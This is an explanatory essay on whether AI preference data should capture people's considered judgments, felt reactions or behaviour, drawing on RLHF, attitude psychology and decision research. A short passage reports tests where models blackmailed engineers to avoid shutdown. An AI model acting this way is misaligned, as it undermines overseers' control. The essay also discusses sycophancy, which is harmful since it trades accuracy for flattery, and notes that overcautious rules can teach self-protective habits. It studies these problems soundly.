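# Which part of human attitudes should AI preference data record: judgment, feeling or behaviour?

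## What preference data record and what an attitude consists of

Preference data are records of how people evaluate the outputs of AI systems. Developers use them to train chatbots and image generators to produce outputs people prefer. Most of the records are choices, in which someone reads two answers and marks the better one. Psychologists call a person's overall evaluation of something an attitude, and they commonly divide it into what the person thinks, feels and does. These often conflict, so AI systems trained on different parts of an attitude may learn different things.

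Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to stay in bed with a sore back. Answer A recommends keeping active and sets out twelve weeks of exercises. Answer B is sympathetic and recommends a week's rest. A rater, someone the developer recruits to evaluate outputs, compares the two using written guidelines that put accuracy first, and marks A as better. But the rater found A a chore to read and rather liked B. The rater also has a bad back and doesn't intend to do the exercises. The developer's records will show only that A beat B.

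### From choices to a trained model

The main use of such records is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system to produce outputs that score well on a model of human preferences. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes its three basic steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' requests. Next they collect preference data and use it to train a reward model, which scores answers. In the last step, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person needs to evaluate anything in that last step because the reward model replaces the raters, but it can reflect only what their choices conveyed.

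RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For tasks such as mathematics, developers can often check an answer automatically, without asking for anyone's opinion. They use preference data mainly for what Lambert describes as style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. People can usually tell which of two answers is kinder or clearer, even though nobody can write a formula for kindness or clarity.

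Turning those choices into scores takes a statistical assumption. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and the logistic function σ turns the gap between them into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

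Training works in the opposite direction, starting from the choices raters made and finding the scores that make those choices most probable. Each comparison adds a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability of the rater's choice under the current scores. If A is one point ahead, a rater who picks A adds a penalty of 0.31 and a rater who picks B adds 1.31. Training adjusts the gap between the scores until the total penalty is as small as possible. If 73 of a hundred raters pick A, that happens at a gap of about 1.

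The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A high reward therefore means that an answer ranks above the alternatives, but it may still be a bad answer. The preference data have the same limit. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just the better of the options, and every answer in a comparison can be wrong.

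The formula also doesn't define "preferred", so the scores track whatever raters choose on, such as accuracy or charm. If 73 raters pick one answer by following the guidelines and 27 pick the other because of how the answers made them feel, the model fits a single score gap of 1 to the whole group and treats the disagreement as noise.

Developers often collect more data than this formula uses. In Anthropic's early RLHF work, which Lambert describes, a labeller held a conversation with the model and chose between two replies on an eight-point scale. The labeller could also write notes and rate the conversation overall. For training, the researchers reduced the eight-point score to a choice of one reply over the other. If the rater with the bad back had written "correct, but a slog" in the notes, the comment would not have changed the reward model.

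It also matters who is choosing. Raters differ from users, who come to the system with a need of their own, as the person with the sore back did. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models, following long instructions that the developer and the data supplier agree on beforehand. Users also provide preference data. ChatGPT has shown some of its users two answers and asked them to choose, the image generator Midjourney trains on which pictures people select, and many applications put a thumbs up and a thumbs down beside each reply. Some companies train on what users click, while others use it only to compare models.

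Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the replies, and traces the question to the AI researcher John Schulman. Users know what they wanted, but they may like an answer just because it agrees with them. The worry is sycophancy, which means telling people what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A rater working from a stranger's prompt has less reason to feel flattered, but has to guess what the stranger needed.

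### Thinking, feeling and doing

Simply Psychology's reference article *Components of Attitude* traces the three-part division of attitudes to Milton Rosenberg and Carl Hovland, who proposed in 1960 that an attitude is a predisposition that triggers cognitive, affective and behavioural responses to its object. Researchers cannot observe the attitude itself, so they infer it from the pattern of responses. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, illustrate the three components with a supporter of the Dutch football club PSV Eindhoven who declares that PSV is the best team (cognitive), rejoices when it scores (affective) and goes to watch it play (behavioural).

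Rosenberg and Hovland also listed the kinds of evidence for each component. For cognition, they listed statements of belief and perceptual judgments. For affect, or felt experience, they listed bodily reactions and verbal reports of feeling. Psychologists now describe affect by its valence (pleasant or unpleasant) and its arousal (calm or excited). For behaviour, they listed overt actions and statements of what a person intends to do.

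Words appear on all three lists, so a verbal answer can report a judgment, a feeling or an intention, depending on the question. Preference data are mostly cognitive because of the questions developers ask, and they could ask different ones. In *Cognitive-Affective Inconsistency and Ambivalence*, Conner, Wilding and colleagues (2020) had people rate a low-fat diet on separate seven-point scales. One ran from harmful to beneficial, two others ran from unpleasant to pleasant and from unenjoyable to enjoyable, and a further set, such as unfavourable to favourable, measured the overall attitude. Each person's inconsistency was the difference between the harmful-to-beneficial score and the average of the two enjoyment scores, from 0 to 6. The rater with the bad back might give answer A a 6 for benefit and a 2 for pleasantness, an inconsistency of 4 that a single choice between A and B would not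 record.

The choice between recording judgment, feeling or behaviour matters only if the three are distinct. The classic test of this is Breckler's (1984) *Empirical validation of affect, behavior, and cognition as distinct components of attitude*. Breckler argued that a fair test must meet five conditions, and that two matter most: it must measure affect and behaviour by nonverbal as well as verbal means, and the object of the attitude must be physically present. The first of the two studies therefore examined people's attitudes to snakes with a snake present. The three-component model fitted the results well, and the correlations between components ran from 0.38 to 0.71. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that two components have in common, which is between about 14% and 50%. The components are therefore related, but each leaves about half or more of the variation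 in either of the others unexplained.

The second study repeated the exercise without the snake and used only verbal reports, and the correlations rose. People's beliefs, feelings and actions seem more consistent when they describe them from a distance than when they respond to the thing itself. Because the study removed the snake and the nonverbal measures together, it cannot show which change raised the correlations. In either case, a developer who tried to find out whether judgment and feeling diverge by simply asking raters about both would probably find less divergence than there is.

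It is uncertain how far this carries over to chatbots. A live snake provokes strong feelings in many people and an obvious urge to back away, while a paragraph about back exercises provokes neither. Breckler's result also did not end the dispute over whether attitudes have parts. In 1979, Richard Bagozzi and Robert Burnkrant had argued for two components, one affective and one cognitive. *Attitude organization and the attitude behavior relation*, a critique of their analysis, conceded that the attitude data alone could not rule out their model. But it showed that single-component models were also plausible, and argued that they had much to recommend them for predicting what people do.

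Many psychologists have since settled on a view that combines parts of each position. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, a handbook chapter, define an attitude as one general evaluation of its object, good or bad, which may rest on feelings, beliefs, a person's sense of their own past behaviour, or a mixture. Someone may favour a political candidate because the candidate makes them happy, is well qualified, or is the sort they have always voted for. Fazio (2007), in *Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations of Varying Strength*, likewise treats an attitude as a summary evaluation, stored in memory, that can come from any of the three sources. Fazio also objects to any definition under which an attitude must show up in behaviour. Such a definition makes it impossible to ask whether people act on their attitudes, because anyone who didn't act on an attitude would not count as having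 one.

The change from components to sources affects which responses a developer needs to record. On the 1960 model, one underlying attitude produces all three kinds of response, so Kaiser and Wilson conclude that, ideally, it should not matter which of them a researcher measures. A developer who believed this could record whichever was cheapest to collect. On the later view, the three are ingredients of an attitude, and people mix them in different proportions. Two raters can approve equally mildly of answer A, one because they respect its accuracy and the other because its tone is a relief, and a signal that picks up only one ingredient will misrepresent one of them.

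### Where the common signals fall

The table below classifies ten signals that developers or researchers could collect. "Judgment" means an evaluation that someone states after thought, either in words or as a choice. "Feeling" means what a person feels while reading or using an output, whether or not they report it. "Behaviour" covers things people do that a developer might take as evidence of preference. "Consequences" are the results of relying on the answer, such as whether the user's back got better.

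| Signal | Component it mostly reflects | Who gives it | Before or after the consequences | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise label | Judgment | Usually a rater, sometimes a user | Before | Moderate: two answers to read |
| Written critique | Judgment | Usually a rater | Before | High |
| Thumbs up | Mixed | User | Usually before | One click |
| Heart reaction | Mixed, closer to feeling | User | Usually before | One click |
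| Facial expression | Feeling | Rater or user on camera | Before, while reading | None |
| Brain signal | Feeling or attention, depending on the measure | Rater wearing a sensor | Before, while reading | None beyond wearing the sensor |
| Gaze | Behaviour, mostly a sign of attention | Rater or user with an eye tracker | Before, while reading | None |
| Edit | Behaviour | User | Usually before, as use begins | Moderate to high |
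| Return visit | Behaviour | User | Often after | Varies |
| Hindsight rating | Judgment | User, or a rater who has seen the outcome | After | Low to moderate |

Several of these placements are rough. People look at a sentence for a long time because it interests them or because it confuses them. They edit an answer because it is poor or because it is good enough to be worth fixing.

The thumbs up and the heart are harder to place than the rest because they don't belong wholly to any one component. Clicking is a deliberate act, so it is behaviour. Its only purpose is to express approval, so it is also something like a very short statement of judgment. It is usually prompted by a quick evaluation that the person has not reasoned through and that may be mostly a feeling. But a developer who uses hearts as a reward, as some have, is not training on affect as directly expressed as a smile or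 a racing pulse, because the user had to notice the reaction, decide that it was worth sharing and pick the heart over the other buttons.

The other columns of the table cause more trouble than these borderline cases, because signals from different components usually differ in other ways too. The difference in effort is the easiest to overlook. Kaiser and Wilson follow the psychologist Donald Campbell in holding that every response has some difficulty, whether it takes time, money or effort or risks social disapproval, and that people make a difficult response only if their attitude is strong enough. Ticking a box against a presidential candidate in a survey is easy, while paying towards a rival's campaign is much harder. They formalise this with the Rasch model, in which the probability of a response is σ(attitude − difficulty), with the same logistic function as in Bradley–Terry. Suppose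 a user's approval of an answer is 1 on this scale. If a thumbs up has a difficulty of 0, the user gives one with a probability of 73%. If a written note of thanks has a difficulty of 3, the probability is σ(−2), about 12%. The same attitude would therefore seem favourable if we counted clicks and unfavourable if we counted notes.

Differences in timing and source can mislead in the same way. A hindsight rating and a pairwise label are both judgments, so if they disagree, the likely reason is what the person learned in between. Return visits record behaviour and pairwise labels record judgment, but return visits also come from users rather than raters, and from people who have experienced the results of an answer rather than only read it. Any of these differences could explain a disagreement between the two. To attribute it to the component, a study would have to measure judgment, feeling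 and behaviour in the same people, about the same answers, at about the same time, using measures that are about equally demanding.

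## The case for training on considered judgments

The main attraction of training on considered judgments is that people can give reasons for them and change them when the reasons turn out to be bad. A developer can therefore teach raters to judge better, ask them why they made a choice, and have someone else check the explanation. Suppose the rater with the bad back had marked answer B as better, and a colleague then showed them good evidence that a week in bed slows recovery. The rater could see that the label was a mistake and correct it. They might still like B's sympathetic tone as much as before, and that would not be a mistake.

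Judgment can also cover problems that don't affect a reader's feelings or behaviour. A false date in a history answer reads like a true one, so it doesn't annoy the reader or put them off coming back. Someone who gets a chatbot's help writing an unfair reference for a former employee may be delighted with it, and the former employee isn't there to object. A rater can catch both problems if they are told to look for them and given enough time to check, but a rater who doesn't look up the date will miss the error too.

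### What "preferred" could mean

In *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2012) distinguishes four ordinary meanings of "preferred". A dog prefers ground beef to dry food in the sense that it enjoys the beef more. Margaret Thatcher preferred one policy to another in the sense that she judged it better. A diner who prefers the soup to the salad may simply be choosing the soup. These three senses correspond closely to feeling, judgment and behaviour. In the fourth sense, a hiring policy gives preference to a group by improving its members' chances, whether or not anyone likes them more or thinks them better.

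Hausman argues that preferences in economics mostly are, and should be, total comparative evaluations, which are judgments that rank the options on everything the person considers relevant. A partial evaluation ranks them on a single criterion. In Hausman's example, Thatcher might object to state health care on ideological grounds but favour strengthening the National Health Service on political ones. To reach a total evaluation, she has to decide how much each consideration counts. That evaluation then determines what she chooses, unless she makes a mistake in acting on it.

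A total evaluation can take feelings and behaviour into account. The rater can count B's kindness in its favour, and can count against A the fact that few people will finish twelve weeks of exercises. But a feeling doesn't take the rest of the evaluation into account, since the pleasure of reading B includes no estimate of how accurate B is.

This gives the case for judgment only limited support, because Hausman was choosing a concept for economists, who want to explain and predict choices. A concept can suit that purpose without being the right thing to train an AI system on. Hausman also concedes that total evaluations take more thought than comparisons of enjoyment and leave more room for mistakes. And most preference data don't record total evaluations. Guidelines that put accuracy first call for something closer to a partial evaluation.

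In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) defend the partial judgments that developers collect. They point out that raters usually assess replies against set criteria, such as truthfulness or how well a reply follows instructions. Raters judge how good a reply is as assistance rather than how much they would like to receive it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a preference contains little information, because it ranks one option above another without recording why. People construct their preferences from values such as honesty and health, which they weigh differently in different situations, so a system that has learned only the ranking has little to go on in a new one. Preferences also change, sometimes for bad reasons, as when people adapt to oppressive conditions or to something addictive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should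 instead meet normative standards for its role, meaning standards for how it ought to behave. For a general-purpose assistant, they sketch an ideal assistant who admits to being unsure what the person wants, leaves hard personal choices to them and may refuse to help them harm others.

Up to this point, preference data are still useful as evidence from which a model can learn the standards. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate the standards, a step that doesn't rely on preference data. They imagine a developer asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Asking more users would measure enjoyment more precisely but wouldn't settle whether the copying is acceptable, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto. They compare the standards to the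 rules of the road that self-driving cars should follow, and we don't work out those rules by asking drivers which of two manoeuvres they prefer.

### Collecting reasons along with choices

Written guidelines are the simplest way to obtain considered judgments. With a rubric, raters also score each criterion separately. Suppose a rater gives answer A scores of 5 for accuracy, 3 for clarity and 2 for warmth, and answer B scores of 2, 4 and 5. If the criteria count equally, B wins by 11 to 10. If accuracy counts three times as much as each of the others, A wins by 20 to 15. The rubric scores show that the result depends on the weight of accuracy, which a single label would not show. The developer can also change the weights later without going back to the raters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a similar arrangement, in which developers train a separate reward model for each value and combine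 the scores differently in different contexts.

Written critiques preserve still more, because raters can mention things that the rubric leaves out. Developers then have to decide how much of the text to use. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods by how far they compress verbal feedback. They range from training a model on the whole critique, together with the original request and a revised answer, to reducing the feedback to a single number.

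*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses critiques to train a reward model, a language model that reads two answers, writes a critique of them and then names the better one. Developers usually train such models by rewarding them for making the same choice as the human. With only two options, a model can often make that choice for the wrong reason. In one example, a model picks the same account of the French Revolution as the human, but it cites the account's structure and says that both accounts are factually correct. The human chose it because the other account contained errors. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the human choice, its critique was flawed about 26% of the time, compared with 44% for one small specialised reward model.

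Each training example contains a request, two answers, the human's choice and the human's written critique. The reward model writes its own critique and makes a choice. A second language model then picks out the main points of both critiques and scores how far they overlap, from 0 to 1. The reward is:

- 0 if the choice is wrong, however good the critique
- 1 if the choice is right but the overlap is 0.5 or less
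- 1 + λ if the choice is right and the overlap is above 0.5, where λ is a bonus of at most 1

Human critiques are expensive, so the researchers also trained a model to predict the bonus for examples that had only a label. This let them use 164,000 comparisons in all.

The reward model improved only slightly. Across seven benchmarks, the smaller of their two models averaged 63.4%, against 61.6% for a version trained without the critique bonus. (Wang and colleagues report 64.8% for the first, but their seven published scores average 63.4%.) The effect was larger when the researchers used each reward model to train a chatbot and had four AI judges compare the results. On average, the judges favoured the chatbot trained with critiques in 52% of comparisons and the other in 39%, with the rest ties. Its answers were also shorter, so the judges weren't just rewarding length.

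These are AI judges' verdicts, and people might disagree with them. The overlap score also takes the human's reasons as correct, so a reward model that identified a different but genuine flaw could lose its bonus. The language model that did the scoring disagreed with the researchers' own assessment in 7 of 49 test cases. Still, the comparison suggests that raters' reasons contain useful information missing from their choices.

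### Writing the reasons first

A critique explains one choice at a time, but a developer can instead write down the reasons in advance and have a model apply them to each case. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used a version of this method since 2023, based on a document it calls a constitution. The earlier constitution was a list of separate principles, such as choosing the response that is least racist or sexist (Beatrice Nolan, *Fortune*, 2026). In January 2026 the company replaced the list with *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes at length how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and explains why.

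According to Anthropic, Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. Those rankings can replace pairwise labels. People then use their judgment mainly to write or revise the document, while Claude makes the individual comparisons. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for how many comparisons human raters still make.

Askell and colleagues expect explained reasons to carry over to new situations better than unexplained rules. In their example, Claude is trained to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that isn't in the person's interest. Claude might then learn more broadly that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. The reward models that Wang and colleagues studied had a similar problem, since they could choose correctly without a good reason. Researchers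 at Anthropic suspect that examples of good behaviour often leave the intended principle unclear. They propose training a model on documents that explain the principles before training it on the examples.

There is some evidence that this kind of training helps. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested older Claude models on fictional ethical dilemmas in which models had sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid shutdown. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, and training on documents about the constitution also helped. These experiments concerned serious misconduct, so they do not show whether a model applying written reasons would choose better than a trained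 rater between two pieces of advice about a sore back.

In the constitution, Askell and colleagues also put judgment above feeling and behaviour when they describe how Claude should act. They accept people's reliance on Claude if those people would endorse it on reflection, and they don't want Claude to be engaging in the way that apps built to hold attention are. By that standard, a return visit counts in Claude's favour only if the user would be glad of it on reflection.

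People who favour considered judgment can welcome the constitution because anyone can read it and argue with it, which is hardly possible with a large private collection of labels. But if a model can produce the rankings from a document, a developer has less need to record raters' judgments at all. Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that judgment is less predictable, less transparent and harder to evaluate than fixed rules, and they keep some fixed rules for cases where mistakes would be especially serious. An auditor can examine the reasons more easily than before, but may find it harder to tell which of them produced a particular ranking.

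### Whose judgment the data record

The main objection to judgment-based data is that raters may be reporting the developer's preference instead of their own, for example when they mark one response as better because the guidelines put accuracy first. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, describe ordinary RLHF data as the work of a small group of contractors who take instructions from an even smaller group of employees. A company that uses a constitution can do without many of these contractors.

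Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this description of the raters' work but deny that it is a fault. They argue that developers use RLHF to teach a model standards, and that it is a mistake to describe it as a way of discovering what people prefer. An examiner is supposed to follow a marking scheme, and students could fairly complain if their marks depended on which essay was more fun to read. Raters' own preferences would make a poor marking scheme because they can shift with the wording and order of the questions.

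This is a good answer to the charge that guidelines corrupt the data. But the data is then only as good as the standards and the raters' ability to apply them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters fail to notice certain kinds of demeaning images, a system trained on their judgments will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest choosing raters from the people most affected by such harm. Their defence also applies most clearly to standards that the people affected have agreed on. A company that writes its own guidelines does not have that agreement, even if it consults outside experts, as Anthropic did.

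Klingefjord and colleagues tried to draw up standards with the public. They recruited 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation, and asked each what a chatbot should consider when answering one of three contentious prompts. In one prompt, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed the participants. If someone began with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", it asked about choices they had made in their own lives and what they had paid attention to at the time. The chatbot then summarised the answers on a "values card", which the participant could edit. One participant's criterion was whether the chatbot could encourage the girl to make her own choice without imposing another agenda. Another was whether it could help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. People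 on opposite sides of the abortion debate might well accept both.

Next, the participants read short stories in which a fictional person moved from one value to another, and voted on whether that person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second, which applied to a particular context. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the leading values, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, which gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a value that ranks highly.

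Among participants, 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, including people whose value had not come out on top. On the abortion prompt, the researchers looked at "informed autonomy", their name for the value that came up most often among people who had faced the decision themselves. As more votes came in, it rose to the top of the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. The researchers take this as a sign that the method can bring out relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts in advance, although it is only one value on one prompt.

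The interviews and votes took a typical participant 15 minutes, far longer than choosing between two answers. GPT-4 also wrote the stories, and the researchers set it up to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so persuasive writing may explain some of the agreement. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet tested a model trained on the graph, so participants approved the standards without seeing how a chatbot would apply them.

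## The case for training on felt reactions

A joke can meet every criterion in a rubric and still fail because nobody laughs. A condolence message or a bedtime story can fail in a similar way, since it is good largely because of how it makes someone feel. A rater can try to judge warmth or humour from a list of features, but people usually find out whether something is funny by noticing whether it amuses them.

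Feelings also matter when an answer has a practical purpose. The person with the sore back may well be better off with answer A, but if they find it a chore to read, a label that ranks A above B leaves out that drawback. The rater's reaction also came before they had formed a verdict or applied the guidelines, so it is less likely than the label to reflect the developer's opinion.

Users report noticing things about models that formal tests miss. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 people, nearly all AI experts or other technical users. Of these, 86% had come across a model that "felt" significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. This is weak support for recording feelings, because "felt" can simply mean "seemed", and when asked what they look for in an answer, 92% of respondents chose correctness and 59% chose clarity.

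### Utility as experience

The philosophical case goes back to Jeremy Bentham, who in 1789 used the word "utility" for pleasure and pain. Economists later used it for the weight people give an outcome in their decisions, as inferred from their choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, call Bentham's sense experienced utility and the later one decision utility, and argue that the two can differ.

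Their example is a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally and the other gives a painful shock. Each morning the patient has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between them, so the two toasters have equal decision utility, even though one hurts to use. Anyone who studied only the patient's choices would conclude that the shock didn't matter.

Kahneman and colleagues start from instant utility, which is how good or bad a person feels at a given moment, with zero as neutral. The total utility of an experience is the sum of its moments. Suppose a chatbot talks the person with the sore back through some exercises, and they rate each minute from −5 to +5:

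- Short session: −3, −3, −3. The total is −9.
- Long session: −3, −3, −3, −1, −1. The total is −11.

The long session is worse because it contains everything unpleasant in the short one plus two more unpleasant minutes. But in the experiments that Kahneman and colleagues review, the average of how people felt at the most intense moment and at the end predicted their later evaluations well, and duration had almost no effect. By this "peak-end" rule, the short session scores −3 and the long one scores (−3 − 1) / 2 = −2, so the person would remember the long session as better.

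One experiment tested this with cold water. In one trial, 32 participants held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one. In a second group of 37 people, who did not have to report their pain during the trials, 65% chose the longer one.

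If people misremember their own experience this badly, the ratings they give after a long conversation with a chatbot may not reflect what it was like. Return visits could reflect the same error, since Kahneman and colleagues argue that people can learn only from the experience they remember. Recording feelings as they occur would avoid the problem. But the same research also gives some support to judgment, because people who compared descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side almost always chose the short one. They went wrong when they relied on memory. The episodes were brief and the participants were passive, so the results may not carry over to an hour's work with a chatbot.

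Adding up moments may look like a convenient simplification, but Kahneman and colleagues derive it from three assumptions. Adding a neutral period changes nothing. Improving a moment never makes the whole worse. And swapping one period for a better one improves the whole, whatever comes before or after it. From these they prove that total utility must rank experiences by

U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is instant utility at time t and v is a function that never decreases and gives zero for a neutral moment. (In the example above, v leaves the ratings as they are.)

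The argument depends most on the third assumption, called separability. It seems false of a detective story, whose early chapters are worth more if the ending is good. Kahneman and colleagues can reply that the reader's pleasure at the ending already includes the contribution of the early chapters. It is harder to accept the consequence that order makes no difference, so that a life that goes from misery to happiness is exactly as good as one with the same moments in reverse. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, also finds philosophical problems with separability and with this neutrality about time.

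### Feeling before thinking

The claim that feelings come first is most closely associated with the psychologist Robert Zajonc. In *Feeling and Thinking* (1980), he argued that people can like or dislike an object before they have identified it and weighed its features, and that liking depends on a system partly separate from the one that reasons. Most psychologists at the time held that identifying and weighing had to come first. People often know at once whether they like a stranger, and when asked why, they say the stranger is "nice" or "interesting". Zajonc pointed out that these words describe the speaker's reaction rather than the stranger.

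Earlier studies had shown that people come to like things they have encountered repeatedly. The best-known evidence that this can happen without recognition came from an experiment with random polygons. Researchers showed 24 people a set of polygons for one millisecond each, too briefly to take them in. The participants then saw pairs of polygons, one old and one new, and said which they liked better and which they had seen before. They picked out the old polygons 48% of the time, no better than guessing, yet 60% of the polygons they preferred were old.

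The psychologist Richard Lazarus disagreed, arguing that emotion always depends on some appraisal of what a situation means for the person. The dispute was partly about what counts as emotion and what counts as thinking. In *On the primacy of cognition* (1984), Lazarus questioned whether a mere sensory preference is an emotion. If a slight liking for one polygon isn't an emotion, the experiment doesn't show emotion without appraisal. Zajonc accepted that the participants must have discriminated between the polygons in some way, and denied only that they had done so consciously. He later restated his position, saying that affect and cognition ordinarily work together, but that affect can sometimes arise without a prior cognitive process. This part of the case for felt reactions needs only that modest claim.

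This applies only partly to chatbots. People can react to a picture or a long list of bullet points at a glance, but they have to read a kind sentence before it can move them, so feelings about text come after some thought, though still before judgment.

The polygon experiment also shows a risk of training on quick reactions. Participants liked the old polygons better because they had seen them before. A model trained on quick reactions might likewise learn to reuse phrases and formats that readers have come to like without knowing why. Even when a quick reaction is free of the developer's influence, it can reflect familiarity rather than quality.

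### When giving reasons makes choices worse

If some feelings are hard to put into words, asking people for reasons could make their choices worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, tested this with 49 students and five strawberry jams that trained experts had ranked from good to bad. After tasting the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the rest wrote about why they had chosen their major. All then rated the jams. For students who wrote about their major, the correlation between their ratings and the experts' ranking was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. For those who analysed the jams, it was 0.11.

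In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some gave reasons, while others evaluated every attribute of every course, much like filling in a rubric. Both groups agreed with expert opinion less than students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that giving reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria, while evaluating many attributes makes the options look more alike.

The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* raises doubts about the jam study. Most participants wrote their reasons only after tasting all five jams, so they may have mixed up the flavours. In an early version, five people wrote about each jam straight after tasting it and agreed more closely with the experts. That is too small a sample to be conclusive. Participants may also have adjusted their ratings to look consistent with what they had just written.

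A more basic problem is that disagreeing with an expert about jam isn't a mistake if you enjoy the jam you picked. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues make this point themselves in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), and in their next experiment they used people's own later satisfaction as the standard. They showed 43 female students five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the other half wrote about their studies. Each student then chose a poster to take home, unobserved.

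Of the students who had not given reasons, 95% took one of the paintings, compared with 64% of those who had. It seems to be easier to say something nice about a joke poster than to explain the appeal of a Monet, and the students' ratings followed what they had managed to say. An average of 25 days later, a researcher phoned to ask questions such as whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and how much they liked it. Students who had given reasons were less satisfied, by about half a point on a standardised scale.

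When they chose, however, they had liked their posters as much as the others did. A developer who collected a label and a written critique then would have seen a confident preference and a sensible explanation, with no sign that the student would regret the choice. This is the best evidence here against relying on critiques alone.

This is still one small experiment. Satisfaction dropped most clearly among students who had taken few art courses, which suggests expert raters may be less affected, but the sample was too small to confirm this. Wilson and colleagues expect the effect only when the reasons that come to mind conflict with the initial feeling. They doubt it would happen with a can opener, since people can easily say what makes one good.

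The result also doesn't mean that people decide better without thinking. *On making the right choice* tested a related theory that people make better complex choices after a period of distraction than after deliberation. It found no such advantage among 399 participants, and its meta-analysis traced the earlier positive results to small studies.

Newer evidence also suggests that people often know why they choose as they do. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 participants in total. In three of them, people made 100 choices between homes or films described by nine attributes, such as size or quality of plot, and then said how much each attribute had mattered to them. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best explained the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the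 two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. Outside observers who saw the same choices were less accurate, so the participants were not just working out their reasons from their own behaviour.

The two sets of findings are compatible because the tasks differed. Morris and colleagues gave people a list of attributes to choose by, while the students with the jam had to put a taste into words. Comparing two answers for accuracy is more like the first task, and deciding which of two poems is better is more like the second. Raters can also report a feeling without justifying it, and Wilson and colleagues note that focusing on feelings doesn't disrupt people's attitudes the way analysing the reasons for those feelings does.

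### Forecasting what other people will choose

Developers use data from a few raters to try to please many users, so it would help to know which part of a rater's response other people share. Neuroforecasting addresses this by using the brain activity of a small group to forecast what a much larger population will do. In *When Brain Beats Behavior* (2017), Alexander Genevsky, Carolyn Yoon and Brian Knutson scanned 30 people while they decided whether to fund projects from a crowdfunding website. Activity in two regions predicted each person's own choices: the nucleus accumbens, which becomes more active when people anticipate a reward, and the medial prefrontal cortex, which helps combine considerations into a decision.

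Only activity in the nucleus accumbens also forecast which projects would reach their funding goals online weeks later, while participants' choices and ratings did not. A second study found the same pattern.

Knutson and colleagues' explanation is that people's early emotional responses are more widely shared than the personal considerations that also go into a choice. Two people may both feel briefly excited by a project, but one has no money to spare this month and the other dislikes the genre. If this explanation is right, we could learn more about a crowd by averaging a few people's feelings than by averaging their decisions.

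Later work extended the finding to online video. In *Brain activity forecasts video engagement in an internet attention market* (2020), Lester Tong and colleagues found that a group's brain activity in the opening seconds of YouTube videos forecast how often and for how long people watched them online, beyond what conventional measures could forecast. *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice* (Genevsky, Tong and Knutson, 2025) compared samples that resembled the wider market with samples that did not. Forecasts from people's choices depended on that resemblance more than forecasts from brain activity did. This would matter to a developer whose raters are unlike its users.

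But these studies forecast what people fund and watch, not whether they benefit from it. A signal that forecasts how long people will watch a video could help a developer build something that holds their attention against their interests. Activity in the nucleus accumbens also has more to do with wanting something than with enjoying it, so it isn't a direct measure of pleasure. Scanning every rater is impractical, so the finding's practical value depends on whether cheaper measures of affect capture the same thing.

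### Early systems that learned from faces and pulses

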